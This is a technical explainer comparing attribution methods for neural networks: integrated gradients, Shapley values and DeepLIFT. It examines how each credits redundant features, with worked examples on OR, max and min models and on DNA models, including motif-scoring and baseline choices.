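Two features are *symmetric* in a model if swapping their values never changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call an attribution method *symmetry-preserving* if it gives symmetric features equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Adding up gradients along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives x₁ and x₂ equal attributions because their values and gradients are equal at every point on the line.

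As with the two TAL1 motifs, symmetry and completeness force an equal split. Any method with both properties, including the Shapley value, gives each feature ½ here, so this result alone is not a reason to prefer integrated gradients.

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a stronger argument. They claimed first that path methods are the only attribution methods with four desirable properties, and then that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Both claims needed correction.

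The first step borrows a theorem from economics. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, studied how to divide the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. In the form that Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, state it, the theorem concerns methods with three properties:

- The shares add up to the total cost.
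- The shares for a sum of two cost functions are the sums of the separate shares (linearity).
- A participant whose demand never affects the cost pays nothing (the dummy property).

Every such method is a path method or an average of path methods, on paths along which demands only rise. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this result to neural networks and added the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions.

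But in Friedman's setting, more demand can never lower the cost, and no participant's share can be negative. A neural network's output can fall as a feature increases, so an attribution method must allow negative scores. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this admits methods whose paths double back, which the theorem was meant to exclude.

For the smooth OR model x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, a path can start at (0, 0), go once around the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), then continue through (1, 0) to (1, 1). x₁ gets 1 each time it rises while x₂ is 0, for a total of 2. x₂ gets −1 when it falls from 1 to 0 while x₁ is 0, and 0 on the rest of the path. The scores still sum to 1, and a method that always looped like this would have all the required properties. Yet it gives x₂ a negative score in a model where raising x₂ never lowers the output.

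Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding a property they call *non-decreasing positivity*. If the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input, no feature may get a negative score. With that addition, every method that has the properties is again an average of path methods whose paths never double back. In the OR example, this rules out the loop but still allows every split from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

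The second step was the claim that "Integrated gradients is the unique path method that is symmetry-preserving." The proof covers only a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. Lerma and Lucas noticed that the definition of symmetry-preserving doesn't apply when two features have different values. A method could take the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) but raise x₁ before x₂ on the way to (1, 3). This method would give x₁ all the credit at (1, 3) and still count as symmetry-preserving.

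Their published counterexample is a formula that bends the path whenever the two features start or end at different values. They say the bent paths never double back, but from (0, 0) to (1, 3) the formula first sends x₁ below zero. A gentler bend avoids this, so their conclusion stands. They call the counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines. They also prove part of the original claim. If two features start equal and end equal, a smooth path on which every feature moves steadily in one direction preserves their symmetry for all models only if it keeps them equal throughout. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), that path is the diagonal.

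*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplies the missing rule connecting the paths for different inputs, called *affine scale invariance*. Under this rule, changing a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must leave the attributions unchanged. If we measure x₂ in units three times as large, the input (1, 3) becomes (1, 1), so the path to (1, 3) must be the path to (1, 1) stretched along the x₂ axis. Symmetry makes the path to (1, 1) the diagonal, which remains a straight line when stretched. The paper proves that, among methods using a single path with no doubling back, only integrated gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

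*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still repeats the original claim, but adds that other paths may preserve symmetry for a particular model. That qualification is correct. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), any path through (½, ½) that never doubles back divides the credit equally. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) chooses a path to suit the model and includes a proof that the result preserves symmetry. However, linearity is no longer guaranteed when the path changes with the model.

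### When the features have different strengths

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can credit redundant features differently when the features are unequal. Let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 in min(1, x₁ + x₂), so that either feature alone is enough to saturate the output. Along the straight line, the sum is 4α, which reaches 1 at α = ¼, so both gradients average ¼. Multiplying by the distances gives x₁ a credit of 1 × ¼ = 0.25 and x₂ a credit of 3 × ¼ = 0.75. The Shapley value gives each feature 0.5, because whichever is added first raises the output to 1 and the other adds nothing.

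| Feature | Removed from the input | Added to the baseline | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| x₂ = 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

x₁ can produce the whole output by itself, even though its score is only 0.25. If x₂ were 99, the score of x₁ would drop to 0.01, and x₁ would still be sufficient. Integrated gradients divides the credit in proportion to how much each feature adds, so a low score doesn't mean that a feature could produce only a small part of the output alone.

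Lundstrom and Razaviyayn express this as an axiom called *proportionality*. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution must be proportional to its value. The axiom comes from cost sharing, where it is natural that if a payout depends only on the total invested, an investor who put in three times as much as another should get three times as much back. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that the axiom seems less obvious for machine learning and that its suitability depends on the application.

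There is a good argument for the uneven split from integrated gradients, though, when the line between one feature and several is arbitrary. Suppose a biologist has recorded a cluster of three motifs, each contributing 1, as the single feature x₂. If she records them separately, the input becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), and both methods give each motif 0.25. The integrated gradients credit is then the same as before, with 0.25 for x₁ and 0.75 for the cluster, but the Shapley value of x₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although neither the sequence nor the model has changed.

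Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give another example in favour of an unequal split, a model that outputs x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credits x₁ with 100/101 of the output, while the Shapley value credits each feature with half. They consider the unequal split equitable and the equal one naive, but doubt that any one attribution method is best for every purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on a different function at (1, 3) and call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other."

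For the TAL1 sequence, the decision depends on what the biologist means by credit. If the network adds up evidence for binding, and a strong match counts as more evidence than a weak one, the proportional split describes where the evidence came from. She can't learn which motifs are sufficient from either method's split, so she still needs the insertion test.

### Many copies

If k features are each sufficient and each equal to 1, the sum along the line is kα. It reaches 1 at α = 1/k, so each feature gets 1/k. Each feature's Shapley value is also 1/k, again because of symmetry and completeness.

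A motif that occurs once in a sequence therefore scores 1, and the same motif occurring 20 times scores 0.05 per copy. A researcher who reports only features that score above 0.1 would omit all 20 copies, even though together they account for the entire output. Mueller's complaint about cutoffs therefore applies to path methods too, but it takes more copies to cause the problem. Ablation misses a fully redundant feature once there are two copies, while a path method with a cutoff of 0.1 misses it once there are ten.

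Shrikumar and colleagues observed this kind of dilution in simulated DNA, where they inserted up to three copies of a motif into each sequence. When a sequence had several TAL1 motifs, their method divided TAL1's importance among them, so the scores fell into tiers.

The simplest solution is to add the scores of all the copies before applying the cutoff. Because of completeness, the total for the 20 copies is 1, the same as when there is only one copy. This only works if the researcher knows which features belong together, which is easy for 20 copies of one motif but harder for two different motifs that substitute for each other.

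### DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, also gives ½ to each input of the OR network, but without following a path. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input, and records how much each unit changed. It then works backwards from the output, assigning the change in each unit to the units that feed into it.

The calculation uses *multipliers*. A multiplier is the part of a unit's change that the method assigns to one of its inputs, divided by the change in that input. It is like a gradient, but for a large step instead of an infinitesimal one. Multipliers also combine like gradients. Multiplying them along each route through the network from an input to the output, then adding the products, gives the overall multiplier for that input.

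Two rules are enough for this network. In a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. In a step with one input and a bend in it, such as a ReLU, the *Rescale rule* sets the multiplier to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. (If the input has barely changed, the method uses the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.)

If z stands for 1 − x₁ − x₂, the number that enters the ReLU, the two runs look like this:

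| Quantity | At the baseline (0, 0) | At the input (1, 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z = 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = max(0, z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from x₁ to z is the weight, −1. From z to h it is ½, because h fell by 1 while z fell by 2. From h to y it is −1. Their product is ½, and since x₁ changed by 1, its score is ½. The same steps give ½ for x₂. Only the middle factor differs from the gradient calculation, where it was 0 because the ReLU was off at the input. DeepLIFT's factor is nonzero because it also uses the baseline, where the ReLU was on.

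At (1, 3) the Rescale rule gives 0.25 and 0.75, again the same as integrated gradients. The two methods must agree in a network with a single ReLU, because z changes at a constant rate along the straight line. The ReLU's average slope along that line therefore equals its total change in output divided by its total change in input.

DeepLIFT takes much less compute than integrated gradients because it scores all the features in a single backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs one pass for each point on the line. Shrikumar and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee had described DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of the Shapley value. At (1, 3), where the Shapley value is 0.5 for each feature, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does not approximate it closely. Shrikumar and colleagues add a second rule, RevealCancel, which comes closer because it treats positive and negative changes separately.

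### The same function, wired differently

With more than one ReLU in a row, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients can disagree, and the Rescale scores can then depend on how the network computes its function. Consider another network for the same OR:

a = max(0, 1 − x₂)

h = max(0, a − x₁)

y = 1 − h

For inputs of zero or more, this gives the same output as the original network. If x₂ is at most 1, then a is 1 − x₂ and the second line is the same as before. If x₂ is greater than 1, both a and h are 0, and y is 1, as in the original.

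At (1, 3), a falls from 1 to 0 while x₂ rises by 3, so the multiplier from x₂ to a is −⅓. The second ReLU's input, a − x₁, falls from 1 to −1 while its output, h, falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ½. The score of x₂ is therefore 3 × ⅓ × ½ = 0.5, and x₁ also gets 0.5. The original wiring gave 0.25 to x₁ and 0.75 to x₂. In the new wiring, the first ReLU caps the effect of x₂ at 1 before x₁ is subtracted, so each feature lowers the second ReLU's input by 1. Integrated gradients gives 0.25 and 0.75 for both networks because it uses only the gradients of the overall function, which are the same for both along the line.

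Sundararajan and colleagues make this objection to DeepLIFT, and they call the property it lacks *implementation invariance*. Their example is a pair of networks that agree on every input, negative ones included:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the output of both networks rises from 0 to 1. The Rescale rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

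Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule, which holds for gradients but not, in general, for ratios of large changes. Their formula doesn't quite show this, because in a simple chain of units the intermediate changes cancel and the ratios multiply correctly. The problem arises when several features feed into one unit, because the Rescale rule then applies a single ratio to all of them, and that ratio depends on how earlier units have changed each feature.

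They argue that this matters in practice because a network with more capacity than it needs can represent the same function with different weights. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point could produce identical predictions but different explanations. That is a serious drawback for a biologist who treats the network as a stand-in for the cell and wants to know which motifs drive the prediction. It matters less to someone studying how the network itself works, who may want the explanation to change when the wiring does. The examples don't establish how much explanations differ between trained networks. In the simplest redundant case, the OR network at (1, 1), both wirings give each feature ½, so the objection has no effect.

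## Choosing the baseline, the output scale and the number of steps

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both gave ½ to each feature of the OR network at (1, 1). To get a similar result from a trained network, the user has to choose carefully which output to explain, which baseline to compare it with, and how finely to sample the path. A poor choice on any of these can again give redundant features zero attribution.

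### Log-odds or probability

Many classifiers compute a score z and pass it through a *sigmoid*, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squashes it into a probability between 0 and 1. The score z is the *log-odds* of that probability p, meaning the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose a network scores two motifs like this:

z = −4 + 8x₁ + 8x₂

| Motifs present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0.018 |
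| One | 4 | 0.982 |
| Both | 12 | 0.99999 |

Removing one motif when both are present lowers the probability by only 0.018. The two ablation scores therefore add up to 0.036, although the motifs together raised the probability by 0.982. Each removal lowers the log-odds by 8, and these two scores add up to the full rise of 16. This network is linear until its last step, so the redundancy comes entirely from the sigmoid, and single ablation works well if the user explains the log-odds rather than the probability.

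Measuring the output in log-odds instead of probability doesn't help when the redundancy arises earlier in the network. If the log-odds are z = −4 + 8·min(1, x₁ + x₂), they equal 4 with one motif or both, so removing just one of the two changes neither the log-odds nor the probability. Max pooling, used in some DNA networks, behaves like this. The network scans the sequence for a motif and passes on only the strongest match, so a second, equally strong copy has no effect on later layers. *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* (Phuycharoen, Zarrineh and colleagues, 2020) reports that max pooling alone causes problems for ablation when a region contains several motifs of the same kind. Passing on the average match as well seemed to reduce the problem, presumably because every copy affects the average.

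In the first example, integrated gradients credits both motifs on either scale, with 0.491 each for the probability and 8 each for the log-odds. But the scale matters when comparing different inputs, so Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the log-odds. In their example, the log-odds are x₁ + x₂ and the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0) the probability is almost 1, so x₁ gets the whole rise of 0.5. At (100, 100) the probability is again almost 1 (they print "close to 0" by mistake), and each feature gets 0.25. The score of x₁ has halved even though its contribution to the log-odds, which is its score on that scale, has doubled from 50 to 100.

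With more than two classes, a *softmax* usually replaces the sigmoid, turning one score per class into probabilities that sum to 1. Adding the same amount to every class's score doesn't change these probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting a feature's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class. With three classes, a motif that adds 5 to one class's score and 2 to each of the others would then get contributions of 2, −1 and −1.

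Phuycharoen and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. They trained networks to predict how the binding of MEIS, a family of transcription factors, differs between tissues in mouse embryos. They checked whether the letters with the highest attributions lay where experiments had found HOXA2, a partner protein whose binding data the networks had never seen. Explaining the scores before the softmax clearly improved the results for both integrated gradients and in silico mutagenesis.

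The probability is still the right output for some questions. A geneticist who wants to know whether a mutation will change the prediction could be misled by a loss of 8 in log-odds, since the model would still predict binding with 98% confidence. A log-odds score also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in probability. The same increase of 8 raises the probability by 0.964 when the first motif is added and by 0.018 when the second is.

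### When there are thousands of outputs

Gradient methods explain one number at a time, but many recent DNA models predict a profile of values along the sequence. Aksu and Vingron (2026) faced this problem in *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* with Corgi+, a network that predicts gene activity and the chemical state of DNA in different cell types. Its inputs include a DNA sequence and the activity levels of 2,891 regulator genes, and it predicts values for 6,144 stretches of 64 DNA letters each.

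To apply integrated gradients to the regulators, Aksu and Vingron had to reduce these predictions to one number. They summed the absolute differences between each prediction and the average over the training cell types. This total doesn't show where along the sequence a regulator acts, or whether it raises or lowers the signal. Keeping the signs would not have solved this, because rises in one place would cancel falls in another.

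The gradient scores still gave sensible results. The highest-scoring regulators in stem cells included the well-known stem cell factors NANOG and POU5F1. But Aksu and Vingron preferred simulated knock-outs for a closer look at individual transcription factors. They either replaced a factor's likely binding sites with random DNA or set the factor's own activity very low, then compared the complete predictions before and after. The comparison shows where the predictions change and in which direction.

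They also list greater accuracy as an advantage, but they had no real knock-out data to test this, and they say the analysis measures only whether the model is consistent with itself. They multiplied the tiny effects by ten to make them visible in a plot. More generally, they found that the model responds little to changes in a single regulator. They suggest this is because one change is diluted among so many inputs and because the simulation leaves out the regulator's indirect effects on other regulators. Redundancy between regulators would also produce a weak response.

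Replacing all of a factor's sites together avoids one form of redundancy, because no copy is left to compensate for the loss of another. It would still miss a factor whose role a different factor can fill.

### The baseline must lack every copy

For redundant features, the most important requirement is that the baseline contain none of them. As with the TAL1 sequence, if the baseline contains even one sufficient motif, the model gives the same output for the baseline and the input, so there is no difference to divide among the features.

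This can happen by accident. A common baseline for DNA is the sequence with its letters shuffled, which breaks up its motifs but occasionally creates a new one. This isn't rare, because motifs are short. A particular six-letter word appears in about 22% of random 1,000-letter sequences, if all letters are equally common and we count only one strand.

Suppose the accidental copy is in a third place, c. The path then removes c and adds the two real motifs, so c falls from 1 to 0 while x₁ and x₂ rise from 0 to 1. The output is min(1, x₁ + x₂ + c), and the sum x₁ + x₂ + c equals 1 + α, which never drops below 1. Every gradient along the path is zero, except at the corner where it starts, so every score is zero.

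With the smooth OR model, the two real motifs instead get ⅙ each and the accidental copy gets −⅓. The scores still add up to zero, but the real motifs keep a third of their proper credit.

Most users average the scores over several shuffled baselines. If 20% of the baselines contain a sufficient match, each motif's average score in the capped model is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, instead of 0.5. The number that contain one also varies by chance. With 20 shuffles we would expect four, but two or six would not be unusual, and the score would then be 0.45 or 0.35. A small difference between two sequences' scores may therefore be due only to their shuffles.

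Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem, because the two scores of 0.4 add up to 0.8, which equals the output at the input (1) minus the average output over the baselines (0.2). A better check is to run the model on each baseline and look for high outputs. Baselines with high outputs should be discarded if the aim is to compare the sequence with DNA that has no TAL1 motif. If the aim is to compare it with typical DNA of the same composition, 0.4 is the correct score, because some of that DNA would be bound too.

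### Three kinds of baseline for DNA

Networks usually take DNA as input in a *one-hot* encoding with four rows, one for each letter. At each position, the row for the letter present contains a 1 and the other three contain 0.

| Baseline | What it contains at each position | Can it contain a motif by chance? | Does it look like real DNA to the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | No letter at all | No | No |
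| Background frequencies | A fraction of every letter, such as 0.3 A, 0.2 C, 0.2 G and 0.3 T | No | No |
| Dinucleotide shuffle | One letter, taken from elsewhere in the sequence | Yes | Mostly |

The all-zero baseline is the simplest and needs only one run. However, Phuycharoen and colleagues point out that the output for an input without letters is not well defined when the network has only seen complete sequences. The network will still produce a number, but the training data doesn't constrain it, and the attributions measure the input against that number.

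Using background letter frequencies as the baseline is a compromise. The first layer of such a network usually applies linear filters, so each filter's output on this baseline equals its average output on random sequences with the same letter frequencies. This no longer holds after the first non-linear step, so the network's final output can differ from its average output on random DNA. Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results on their simulated TAL1 data with this baseline and also with shuffled sequences.

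A *dinucleotide shuffle* rearranges the letters while keeping the same number of each adjacent pair, such as CG or AA. The scores then mostly reflect how the letters are arranged, not the sequence's composition. One shuffle is not enough, even if it contains no accidental motif, because any position where it has the same letter as the original gets a score of zero. If all four letters are equally common, this affects about a quarter of the positions in each shuffle.

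In *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon*, Krumwiede, Hollaus and colleagues (2026) studied a stretch of DNA that switches on an interferon gene when the antiviral protein MORC3 is missing. It has seven nearly identical core repeats of 192 letters, and the motif cluster contains 45 binding sites for the transcription factor PU.1. The researchers trained networks to predict how open the DNA is with and without MORC3, then applied DeepLIFT/SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines. For each sequence, they used 20 dinucleotide shuffles as baselines to disrupt the motifs while keeping the composition.

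A baseline for redundant features should break up all the copies together, and shuffling the whole sequence does this. But a sequence with this many PU.1 sites also contains many of the letter pairs that make them up, so its shuffles probably recreate a site more often than shuffles of ordinary DNA would. This makes it especially worthwhile to check the model's output on each shuffle.

Krumwiede and colleagues also used in silico mutagenesis on a different network, Enformer. They first replaced the seven repeats with seven copies of their consensus sequence, which did not alter the network's predictions. They then changed the same letter in all seven copies at once, producing 192 × 3 = 576 mutants. This left no intact copy to compensate for the change, but the method requires knowing in advance which letters belong together.

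Real DNA can also serve as a baseline. Phuycharoen and colleagues compared an all-zero baseline with an average over ten real enhancers, regions that boost gene activity, in which experiments had not detected MEIS. The real regions consistently gave better results, but the improvement could have come from using real DNA, from using ten baselines instead of one, or from both.

### How many steps

Sarpong and Commey say that approximating the integral in integrated gradients typically takes 20 to 300 steps. With the midpoint rule, the program divides the line into equal intervals and computes the gradient at the middle of each.

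Twenty steps can be far too few. Consider a steep OR-like model,

f = sigmoid(100(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5))

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output rises from almost exactly 0 to almost exactly 1, so each feature should get 0.5. At a fraction α of the way along the line, the sigmoid's argument is 200(α − 0.25). Nearly all of the rise therefore happens close to α = 0.25, within an interval about 0.05 wide.

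With 20 steps, the points are 0.05 apart, and the two nearest to the rise are α = 0.225 and α = 0.275. The sigmoid's argument is −5 at the first and 5 at the second. The slope of a sigmoid with output p is p(1 − p), which is 0.00665 at both points. The output changes along the line at 200 times this rate, or 1.33. The other points contribute almost nothing, so the estimated total is (1.33 + 1.33)/20 = 0.133. Each feature gets about 0.066 instead of 0.5.

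| Steps | Score of each feature | Sum | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.500 | 5.000 | +4.000 |
| 20 | 0.066 | 0.133 | −0.867 |
| 40 | 0.353 | 0.707 | −0.293 |
| 45 | 0.498 | 0.995 | −0.005 |
| 50 | 0.572 | 1.144 | +0.144 |
| 100 | 0.499 | 0.998 | −0.002 |
| 200 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The last column is a check on the estimate. By completeness, the exact sum is f(x) − f(x′), which takes only two runs of the model to compute, so any difference from that value is an error in the estimate. The estimated sum can be too large or too small. With 10 steps, it is five times too large because one point falls exactly on the steepest part of the curve and represents a tenth of the whole line.

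The gap doesn't shrink steadily as the number of steps increases. The sum is nearly correct with 45 steps but worse with 50, because the result depends on where the points fall. A sensible procedure is to increase the number of steps until the gap is small, then double the number of steps and confirm that the gap stays small.

Comparing the results from two small numbers of steps without this check is less reliable. Shrikumar and colleagues found that 5 and 10 steps gave comparable results on images of handwritten digits, and took this as a sign that more steps would make no difference. That may well be true of those images, where gradient times input also performed about as well. But in the steep model above, 4 and 8 steps also agree, and both give a sum of almost zero.

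DNA models can need many more steps. Phuycharoen and colleagues needed as many as 512 to bring the sum of the scores reliably within 5% of the correct difference. However, 16 steps found the HOXA2 sites nearly as well, even though the scores then summed to more than that difference. They conclude that exact completeness doesn't seem necessary for ranking features in this case.

The steep model suggests why. Both features have the same gradient at every point on the line, so a poor estimate shrinks or inflates their scores equally, without changing their order. The order can change when features act at different points along the path. If we add a third feature that contributes 0.1·x₃ to the output, its score is exactly 0.1 with any number of steps. With 20 steps, x₃ ranks above x₁ and x₂, which get 0.066 each, although their true scores are five times as large as that of x₃.

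More steps take more time, particularly with several baselines. Using 512 steps for each of 20 shuffles takes 10,240 gradient computations per sequence, whereas DeepLIFT needs only 20 backward passes. Sarpong and Commey describe a faster approach called *expected gradients*, which averages over many random draws of a baseline and a point on the line. Steep models are hard for this method too. In the example above, only about one draw in 20 would land on the rise, so the estimate would be noisy without many draws.

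It is often better to concentrate the steps where the output changes most. A few forward passes along the line show that the output is still almost 0 at α = 0.2 and almost 1 at α = 0.3. Placing all 20 steps between those two values gives a sum of 0.9999, with no more gradient computations than the estimate that gave 0.133.

Explaining the log-odds removes the difficulty in this example because they are linear, 100(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), so a single step gives the exact answer of 100 for each feature. In a trained network, earlier layers can still make the log-odds change steeply, so the completeness check is still needed. The check detects only errors in the sampling, so it does not reveal a contaminated baseline. Some failures on strongly non-linear models also persist regardless of the number of steps.

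### Other paths

The straight line also has drawbacks that more steps can't fix. Sarpong and Commey point out that a line from an all-zero baseline may start far outside the training data, where training hasn't constrained the model's gradients. They also argue that long flat stretches of the path can dilute the scores of important features. Completeness makes this second concern less serious. Half of the path in the original OR network is flat, yet the features still share the full credit, because flat stretches don't change the scores. They mainly waste steps, and in a real network they may add some noise.

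Guided Integrated Gradients uses the model's gradients to choose the path. Sarpong and Commey say that this method keeps completeness but loses symmetry because the path depends on the gradients. This contradicts the proof in the paper that introduced the method. But two symmetric features have equal gradients whenever they have equal values, so a gradient-based rule can keep those values equal along the path as long as it treats ties equally.

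Another response is to use a path that stays close to real data. For images, Sarpong and Commey describe a path that starts from a heavily blurred picture and gradually sharpens it. Such paths should make the gradients more trustworthy, but they can undo the equal split between redundant features. Suppose the left TAL1 motif often occurs alone in the training sequences and the right one never does. A path that follows the data would then add the left motif first and give it all the credit. The split would reflect which combinations are common in the data, even though the model treats the two motifs identically.

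In *Greedy PIG*, Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) deliberately give up the equal split because they want a small set of features that is enough to preserve the model's output, and redundant copies get in the way. Their algorithm runs integrated gradients, fixes the highest-scoring features at their input values, and repeats the process on the remaining features for as many rounds as the user wants.

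The model min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4x₃ illustrates the effect when every feature goes from 0 to 1. Ordinary integrated gradients gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Keeping only the two highest-scoring features, x₁ and x₂, lowers the output from 1.4 to 1. If Greedy PIG selects one feature per round, it starts with x₁ or x₂, which are tied. If it selects x₁ and fixes it at 1, the first part of the model is already at its maximum, so x₂ now scores 0 and x₃ scores 0.4. It therefore selects x₃ next, and keeping x₁ and x₃ preserves the full output of 1.4.

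This is the better choice for someone who wants a short list, but as a way to divide credit it has the same defect as ablation. The final scores are 0.5 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 0.4 for x₃, which add up to 0.9 instead of 1.4, and x₂ gets nothing only because the method broke the tie in favor of x₁. Axiotis and colleagues say that their formulation doesn't suit applications where all redundant features should receive equal scores. The straight line is better for a biologist who wants to know every motif that the network responds to.

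## Where path attribution fails on strongly non-linear models

Path attribution along a straight line credits both TAL1 motifs only if the output responds to each of them somewhere on that line. Some models respond to only one of two redundant features along the whole line. Others respond to both, but the responses cancel out, and a few have no gradient to add up.

### When the larger feature takes all the credit

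The function max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of its two inputs, so it computes OR when the inputs are 0 or 1. Suppose one motif matches slightly better than the other, which makes the input (1, 0.9). The points on the line from (0, 0) to this input are (α, 0.9α), so x₁ is larger everywhere after the start. The gradient there is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0.

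| Method | x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 0.9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

On its own, x₂ would produce an output of 0.9, but ablation and integrated gradients both give it a score of zero. The Shapley value credits x₂ with 0.45, the average of the 0.9 it adds when it comes first and the 0 it adds when it comes second. The completeness check doesn't reveal the problem, because the integrated gradients scores of 1 and 0 add up to the right total. Using more integration steps doesn't help either, because a single step already gives the exact integral.

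Sundararajan and Najmi describe a connection between the two methods that explains the difference. Suppose we divide each feature into many small pieces, add all the pieces in random order, and average over the orders. As the pieces shrink, the random paths approach the straight line, and for a smooth model the result approaches integrated gradients. With large pieces, x₂ sometimes gets well ahead of x₁ and raises the output, but with tiny pieces the two features grow almost in step, so this practically never happens.

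If the two motifs match equally well, the formula is undefined for this function, but software still returns a number. Most programs set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so at (1, 1) x₂ gets all the credit if the network computes the maximum as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), and x₁ gets it all if the network computes it as x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Max pooling in DNA networks has the same effect. Suppose the pooling comes directly after the first layer's filters, and every position has the same match score in the baseline, as with all-zero and background-frequency baselines. Then the strongest match in the input has the highest score along the whole path and receives all the credit.

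Shuffled baselines soften the result somewhat because their match scores vary by chance. Suppose the shuffled sequence has a weak match of 0.2 at the second motif's position. The path then runs from (0, 0.2) to (1, 0.9), and x₂ is larger until α = ⅔. Its credit is 0.7 × ⅔ = 0.47, and x₁ gets 0.33. If the weak match is at the first motif's position instead, x₁ gets 0.8 and x₂ gets 0. Averaged over these two baselines, x₁ gets 0.57 and x₂ gets 0.23. The second motif now receives some credit, but the amount depends on the strength of the chance matches.

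Another remedy, which Lundstrom and colleagues attribute to Smilkov and colleagues, is to add random noise to the input and average the integrated gradients. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each feature, the scores at (1, 0.9) become about 0.78 and 0.24. But the split depends on the amount of noise, and it's unclear what noise would mean for a DNA letter.

Attributing 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂ is also reasonable. The output is exactly 1 because of x₁, and x₂ could have had any value below 1 without changing it. Integrated gradients therefore correctly identifies which match the pooling layer passed on, but it is misleading as an explanation of why the output is above a cutoff of 0.5 for "bound", because either motif alone would be enough.

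### The minimum, and credit that falls as a feature rises

The published version of this dispute is about the minimum. Sundararajan and colleagues made their remark about a "somewhat subjective" preference when comparing the two methods on min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1, and the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and Najmi also find it reasonable to credit only the smaller, "critical" variable, using the input (5, 1). (They print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for that input. With a zero baseline both should be ½, because the output stays at 0 until both features are present.)

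The minimum is AND-like, so the error differs from the one with the maximum. A workshop with one bicycle frame and three saddles can build one bicycle. Another frame would let it build a second, but another saddle wouldn't, which is why integrated gradients credits only the frame. But the workshop couldn't build any bicycles without saddles. Single ablation gives both parts a score of 1, so here it identifies a necessary feature to which integrated gradients gives no credit.

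A smoother function shows that the sharp corner isn't the only cause. Take x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), with the output at (0, 0) set to 0. Its gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)², which is constant along any line from the origin, so the credit for x₁ is x₁x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)². With x₂ fixed at 1, the scores are:

| x₁ | Output | Integrated gradients for x₁ | Shapley value for x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
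| 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

As x₁ grows from 1 to 9, the output rises, yet the integrated-gradients score of x₁ falls by almost two thirds. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) uses this function as a counterexample to *demand monotonicity*, the requirement that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it must not lower its attribution. Baseline Shapley always meets this requirement. In the paper's example, a model uses a person's number of past-due payments, and if one more past-due payment raises the prediction, the attribution of that feature would be expected to rise too.

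Sundararajan and Najmi show that, among methods that share a set of other standard properties, only Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity and only integrated gradients satisfies proportionality. Choosing between the two methods is therefore partly a choice between these two properties. In a model without bottlenecks, the methods can give similar attributions. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, and the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

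### RevealCancel

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, for cases like the minimum. The Rescale rule uses one multiplier for everything that enters a ReLU, so it misses a rise and a fall that cancel out before the ReLU. RevealCancel uses one multiplier for the rise and another for the fall.

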